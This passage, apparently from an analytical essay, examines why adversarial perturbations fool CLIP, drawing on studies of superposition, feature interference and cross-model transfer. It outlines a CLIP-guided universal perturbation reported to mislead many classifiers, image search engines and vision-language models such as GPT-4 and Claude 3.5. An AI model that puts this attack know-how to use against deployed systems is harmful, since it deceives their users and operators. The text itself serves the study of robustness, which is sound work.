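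Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition could be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to store 100 features in 20 dimensions. The more superposition a network used, the more vulnerable it was, and adversarial training reduced the superposition. They also studied a real network, ResNet18, using sparse autoencoders, which break an internal vector into features, only a few of which are active at once. In the last stage, an average of 126 features were active for ordinary images and 351 for images attacked with PGD. With a weaker one-step attack, the average was 128, so not every added pattern causes such a rise.

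Gorton and Lewis also reinterpret the mislabelled-training experiment. They argue that a perturbation activates an odd combination of features that are each useful in ordinary photos, and that a new classifier can learn from the combination. They could not directly change the amount of superposition in a real network, so they can't say how much of its vulnerability superposition causes.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues tested more exact predictions in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025). For an artificial task with more classes than dimensions, they calculated the best perturbation from the overlaps between features. The perturbations that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the calculated one. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Attacks transferred between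 separately trained networks 5% of the time when the networks arranged their features differently, and 98% of the time when correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement.

Stevinson and colleagues found the same effect in image classifiers with a narrow last layer. An attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the one for "horse". When the layer had two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, overlaps between the class vectors predicted such side effects with a correlation of 0.89, but with ten dimensions the correlation was only 0.16. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but is not the only cause.

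In CLIP, text embeddings serve as the class vectors, and the smaller versions have to fit ImageNet's 1,000 names into 512 dimensions. According to Stevinson and colleagues' formula, an attack that moves the embedding from class s towards class t changes the score of any other class c in proportion to

v(c) · [ v(t) − v(s) ]

With the text similarities that Deka and colleagues measured, an attack from "a woman" towards "a person" raises the score of "a person" in proportion to 0.10 and lowers the score of "a woman" by the same amount. It also raises the score of "a human" in proportion to 0.04, although the attack doesn't target that name. This interference is the text encoder's own contribution to transfer.

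### What each explanation predicts for CLIP

| If the perturbation works through | With new names in the same CLIP | On other networks | When a new classifier trains on the perturbed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-robust features of the target class | Error persists with names and descriptions that fit real photos | The same error is common | It learns to recognise real photos |
| A quirk of one image encoder | Error persists if the text embeddings are arranged alike | The same error is rare | It learns the visible content instead |
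| Shortcuts of CLIP's training method | Error persists, as for real features | Common only on networks trained like CLIP | It learns little unless it trains like CLIP |
| Interference between features | Error persists according to overlaps between features | Common if the networks arrange their features alike | It may learn from the combination of features |

Every explanation in the table is consistent with the error surviving a change to a close synonym. Fort's "toad" example therefore gives no reason to prefer one explanation over another, and his antlers example gives only a weak reason. The explanations differ in what they predict for other networks and for training on the perturbed images.

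Combining the mislabelled-training experiment with Fort's would be especially informative. The combined experiment would perturb photos so that CLIP assigns them chosen wrong class names, sort them by whether the error survives a new set of names, and train a new classifier on each group with the target classes as labels. If, at equal margins, the group that survives renaming produces a classifier that is more accurate on real photos, then transfer across names is a sign of real features. If both classifiers are equally accurate, survival under renaming mostly reflects the text encoder.

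A sparse autoencoder trained on activations from CLIP's image encoder would allow a more direct test of whether a perturbation works through real features or through interference. A perturbation towards "dog" that works through real features should activate features that are also active for photos of dogs, while one that works through interference should weakly activate many features, most of them unrelated to dogs.

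### Closeness to the concept in embedding space

Fort's claim can mean that the perturbed image's embedding lies close to texts about the class, that the image contains patterns common to real photos of the class, or that it looks like the class to a person. His experiment measures the first of these.

The word ranking in the CLIPure study supports this reading. For an attacked picture of a valley, wrong labels such as "stupa" spike at the top of the ranking, which means that the picture moved towards particular words. Other attacks raise an image's similarity with nearly every text, as CLIPMasterPrints probably do in part. As a baseline for a picture without content, Zhang and colleagues compared the same list of words with an image of pure noise, and most words scored about 0.15.

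This result comes from a single picture, though, and the attack used the ImageNet names that formed the spike. If related words from outside the class list, such as "pagoda", rise in such a ranking along with "stupa", and by more than their text similarity to "stupa" predicts, the picture has moved towards something broader than one label.

An attacked image's embedding can also be close to the text for a class without being close to photos of that class. Zhang and colleagues plotted embeddings for 30 CIFAR-10 images, and the unaltered images, the attacked images and the texts formed three separate groups. In another plot, an airplane image attacked towards "truck" appeared as an outlier. Such plots can exaggerate gaps because they reduce hundreds of dimensions to two, but a measurement on 512 ImageNet images is consistent with them. Similarity to the bare template "a photo of a." separated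 attacked from unaltered images far better than a model of ordinary pixels did.

The embedding of the attacked valley image also kept some information about the original scene. When Zhang and colleagues moved it step by step towards the region of ordinary photographs, CLIP's answer changed from "stupa" to "mountain" and then to "valley". If the attack had produced the embedding of a real stupa, the answer should have stayed "stupa".

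They turned this procedure into a defence and initially reported robust accuracy of up to 79.3% on ImageNet at 4/255. They have since traced such high figures to a programming error that hid the gradient from the attack. In corrected tests at 8/255, one version of the defence scored 3.32% on CIFAR-10 and the other fell to 0.1%. An attacker who knows about the defence can therefore get around it, so the separation between attacked and ordinary embeddings may hold only for attacks that don't account for it.

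A supporter of Fort can argue that none of this matters for classification. CLIP chooses a class by comparing an image with texts, so it has no other test of whether an image looks like a toad than whether it matches "toad" better than any other name. The sceptic's best answer is that a random embedding with the same lead for "frog" would often match "toad" as well, without containing any features. Fort's examples justify saying that the error extends beyond the exact word. To say that the image represents the concept, he would need it to beat this text-encoder baseline, preferably with descriptions that CLIP can match to real photos.

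### Patterns that real photos share

Classifiers without a text encoder offer a better test of whether perturbations made with CLIP contain real features. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, used CLIP to compute a single perturbation T that makes many different images look like a chosen class to other models. The attack compares two directions:

image direction: u(x + T) − u(x)

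text direction: v(target name) − v(name of the class in the picture)

Training adjusts T until the image direction matches the target's text direction better than those of the other class names. A targeted attack on a single picture also shifts the image direction along the difference between two names' text directions, but T has to produce this shift for every picture. Random changes of scale, rotation and position during training keep T from relying on exact pixel positions. The attacker needs the class names and some public images, but doesn't need access to the victim model or its training data.

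Xu and colleagues tested 85 models on four datasets and counted an attack as successful only if the victim model assigned the image to the chosen target. The best success rates were 99.4% on CIFAR-10, 98.19% on CIFAR-100, 92.1% on Caltech-101 and 85.1% on ImageNet. Success rates were as high as 84% on image search engines such as Google's and Baidu's, and 80% on vision-language models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5.

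These results are much harder to attribute to the text encoder than Fort's. An ordinary classifier's "truck" unit has no connection to the word "truck" or to CLIP's embedding of it. If a perturbation guided by that word makes the classifier output "truck", something in the perturbation must raise the "truck" score in both models, even though they were trained on different images. This is what Ilyas and colleagues would predict. It also counts against the strictest reading of Li and colleagues, since the patterns carry over from CLIP's training method to supervised learning.

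The objection is that this attack selects for shared features, because a perturbation that has to work on every picture, after random scaling and rotation, can hardly rely on quirks. Nakkiran's attack instead searches for errors that no other network makes. Perturbations that work on every image also tend to need larger budgets, such as the 12/255 that Huang and colleagues used. At that size, a perturbation may also carry robust features, which would make its success weaker evidence about non-robust ones.

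Perturbations made for one image on one encoder can fail to transfer to others. The adversarial illusions made on one OpenCLIP encoder never fooled another with a different architecture, even though both were trained on images and captions. Those illusions were optimized for thousands of steps with a different loss from Fort's, which may have fitted them closely to a single encoder.

CLIP therefore does use features that other classifiers share, and an attacker can exploit them using class names alone. A simple way to test whether Fort's own perturbations exploited them is to run a few classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 on his perturbed airplanes and count how often they predict "frog". If the perturbations exploited only a quirk of CLIP's image encoder, these classifiers would rarely predict "frog", even if CLIP labeled the images "toad" under every list of names.

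### Resemblance to people

Fort's perturbed airplane still looks like an airplane to a person, as expected, since robustness tests use small budgets to keep it that way. This is little evidence of whether the perturbation contains real features, because a pattern can predict the class very well and still be invisible to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper on the findings of Ilyas and colleagues, suggests that people may miss such features because their eyesight is less acute, or because they cannot take in fine patterns spread across a whole image.

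Optimising an image for CLIP can, however, produce something that people recognise. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, started with no photograph and raised an image's similarity to a text such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland". Changing the pixels directly gives a picture that matches the text almost perfectly and looks like noise. They got recognisable volcanoes by writing the image as a sum of layers at different resolutions:

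I = ½ + ½ · tanh( Σᵣ resize(Pᵣ) )

Pᵣ is a layer of r by r pixels, enlarged to the full 224 by 224, with r running from 1 to 224. Tanh keeps brightness within the allowed range. The optimisation adjusts all the layers together for 100 steps, each using 32 versions of the picture altered by random shifts and noise.

The formula can still produce any image, including noise, because the finest layer can set each pixel separately, but it changes how fast different patterns grow. A single value in the 14 by 14 layer controls a block of about 256 pixels, and its gradient is roughly the sum of those pixels' gradients. In a noise-like pattern, the gradients of neighbouring pixels have opposite signs and nearly cancel, whereas in a broad patch of colour they add up. Gradient steps therefore build large shapes first. The finished pictures have about the same balance of coarse and fine detail as natural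 photographs.

Fort and Whitaker tested which parts of the method matter. Random shifts, noise and several CLIP models gave the picture some structure, but it became coherent only with the layers. A single CLIP model was enough, though some models produced poor images for no obvious reason.

Written words can also raise a picture's similarity to a text, as in the sticker effect. To keep words out of their pictures, Fort and Whitaker had to lower the similarity with the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" at the same time. Noise, lettering and a recognisable volcano can therefore all match the same text, and a high similarity alone doesn't show which of them a picture contains. For example, the match between Fort's perturbed airplane and the description of a deer doesn't show that CLIP has detected antlers.

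The result is still encouraging for Fort's broader claim. CLIP can guide an optimiser to a convincing picture of a volcano only if its encoders capture much of what volcanoes look like, so it cannot be relying on quirks alone. However, *Direct Ascent Synthesis* places no limit on how much the pictures can change, while an adversarial perturbation with a budget of 2/255 can change each pixel by less than 1% of the brightness range. The method shows what CLIP's features contain, but not which of them such a small perturbation uses.

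Fort and Whitaker's method can also start from the embedding of a picture instead of a text, and it recovers the main elements of the scene from those 512 numbers. One could give it the embedding of a perturbed airplane picture that CLIP labels "deer". If the result showed a recognisable deer, that would suggest the perturbation had changed the embedding much as a real deer would. If it showed an airplane, the embedding would have kept most of the original scene and changed only enough to alter CLIP's answer.
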